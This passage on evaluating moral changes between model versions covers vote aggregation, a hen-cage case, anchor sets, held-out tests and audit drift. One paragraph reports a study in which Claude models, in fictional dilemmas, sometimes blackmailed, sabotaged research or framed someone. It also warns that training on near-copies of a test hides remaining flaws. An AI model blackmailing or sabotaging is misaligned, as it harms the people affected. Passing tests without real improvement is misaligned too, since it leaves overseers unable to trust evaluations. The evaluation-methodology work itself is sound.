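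Taking a vote is less helpful than it sounds. Snoswell and colleagues point out that pooled judgments can be inconsistent even when every individual's are consistent. Suppose three reviewers agree that moving the hens is wrong only if it causes serious suffering and that suffering outweighs the saving:

| Reviewer | Serious suffering? | Outweighs the saving? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | No | Yes | No |
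| Campaigner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shopper | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A developer will learn more by asking each reviewer whether a reasonable person could defend the change, and on what grounds.

### The hens, from flag to decision

Version B reversed its verdict on all 12 animal cases, and the reversals persist. The cases are clear, and the recorded verdicts match the replies. Both versions describe the cages the same way and state that hens feel pain, so new factual information does not explain the reversals. When the prompt specifies that animals count, B still answers "permissible".

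B's stated reason is that shoppers benefit. The tester changes the case so that the farmer keeps the two cents, then removes the saving, then makes the cages so tight that the hens break bones. B's verdict is "permissible" every time, so neither the benefit to shoppers nor the amount of suffering affects it.

The panel disagrees about the original case, and B's answer to it was within the range of reasonable disagreement. But nobody on the panel, including the farmer who defends the cages, will defend breaking hens' bones for no benefit. The developer can therefore reject or repair the update because B is indifferent to any amount of suffering, without settling whether two cents justifies a smaller cage.

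Concern for animals sometimes falls from one released model to the next. In *Speciesism in AI*, the share of statements that Gemini models called morally wrong dropped by about 6 percentage points with each of the three versions tested. That doesn't show indifference, since a model can condemn fewer statements and still weigh suffering, so the same follow-up questions would be needed. Existing tests can supply some of them. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* describes MANTA, which puts animal welfare issues into ordinary requests and then challenges the model's answer three times to see whether its position holds.

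### When B gives animals more weight

Suppose the update had gone the other way, so that A condemned the smaller cages but accepted egg farming, while B condemns egg farming no matter how well the farmer treats the hens.

The early checks are the same. If B objects because of what the hens experience, its objection should disappear when the tester replaces them with crowded tomato plants. The tester can also check B against firm judgments about people, for instance by asking whether it would now save two dogs before a child. The models in *Speciesism in AI* chose one human over several animals more often than people did, so a model could give animals somewhat more weight without becoming unusual on that measure.

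Suppose B passes all of this. Common opinion is a poor guide to the remaining question, because most people eat eggs and so have something to lose from B's verdict. Rawls's conditions were meant to exclude judgments made with that kind of stake. Rawls also allowed for deep revision. A Harvard University course handout quotes the remark that "we may want to change our present considered judgments" once we see the principles behind them. B could therefore be right where most people are wrong, but the same defence is available for any strange view, so it isn't enough to approve the change. A mixed panel will probably stay divided.

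A workable rule is to ask whether the developer would have made the change on purpose and defended it in public. If not, restoring A's behaviour at least avoids settling a contested question by accident in training for everyone who uses the model. The rule favours the status quo, which is a drawback because A's acceptance of egg farming may have been just as accidental. Anthropic expects parts of its constitution to look "deeply wrong in retrospect", in a passage thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. The developer could also have the model set out the disagreement without giving a verdict. That seems fairer to users, but it would make later drift harder to detect because there would be no verdict to compare.

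### Adding decided cases to the anchor set

Once reviewers have decided a case, they can add it to the anchor set, which then covers a subject it used to miss. The version of the hen question with broken bones and no saving can go in with a single right answer. The original version shouldn't, because the panel never agreed on one, but it can still be useful under a looser standard that accepts either verdict, provided that the verdict changes when the suffering becomes extreme.

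Training the model on these cases until it passes may not improve its behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, and examples that also explained the ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, and the paper warns that such training makes remaining problems harder to detect. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, worked as well on the test and better on an audit.

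A developer who trains on the hen cases might likewise produce a model that protects hens and ignores calves. The developer could detect this by holding back whole subjects, for example by training on hens and pigs and testing on calves and fish. Holding back only a few wordings of the hen question wouldn't reveal it.

Held-back cases also become less reliable when developers reuse them to choose between versions. Suppose ten candidate versions would each pass 80% of such cases in the long run, and the developer tests them all on the same 50. The standard error of each score is about 5.7 points, so the best of the ten will score around 89% by luck alone. That score overstates how well the version will do on new cases. A second held-back set, opened only for the final candidate, avoids the problem.

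### When a result expires

A clean result describes one version of a model, served in a particular way, on the dates of the test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how well such a result remains valid over time. In September 2025, four models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. A year later, two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service.

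OpenAI still served the fourth, GPT-4.1, under the same dated name, but the nine effects Facchini measured had changed significantly as a group (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names disappeared. Facchini detected no further change in a repeat five weeks later. No single effect's change passed the strictest test, so the evidence is for a change in the overall pattern, and Facchini can't tell what caused it.

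All 16 runs, across five providers, favoured founders from elite universities, but the bias varied in size and could change form. Between DeepSeek's older model and its successor, the gap in amounts among funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403, while the gap in how often founders got any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Someone who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. Similarly, rerunning only the old hen cases on B's successor could miss that its indifference had moved from hens to fish.

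Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a provider announces a model's retirement, redirects requests to another model, or changes the fingerprint that identifies its system. Stated notice periods range from none to six months, and in the two cases where Facchini could check the actual notice, providers gave three months instead of six. Providers also make some changes without announcing them. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks while its name stayed the same, although with only one repeat this could be ordinary variation. Customers should therefore also rerun a small fixed set of cases every few weeks, and store the date, the model's reported name and the exact prompt with every reply.

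An organisation that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has more control. Its test results should remain valid until it changes the model's parameters, standing instructions or reasoning settings, or until people start asking the model about subjects the test didn't cover.
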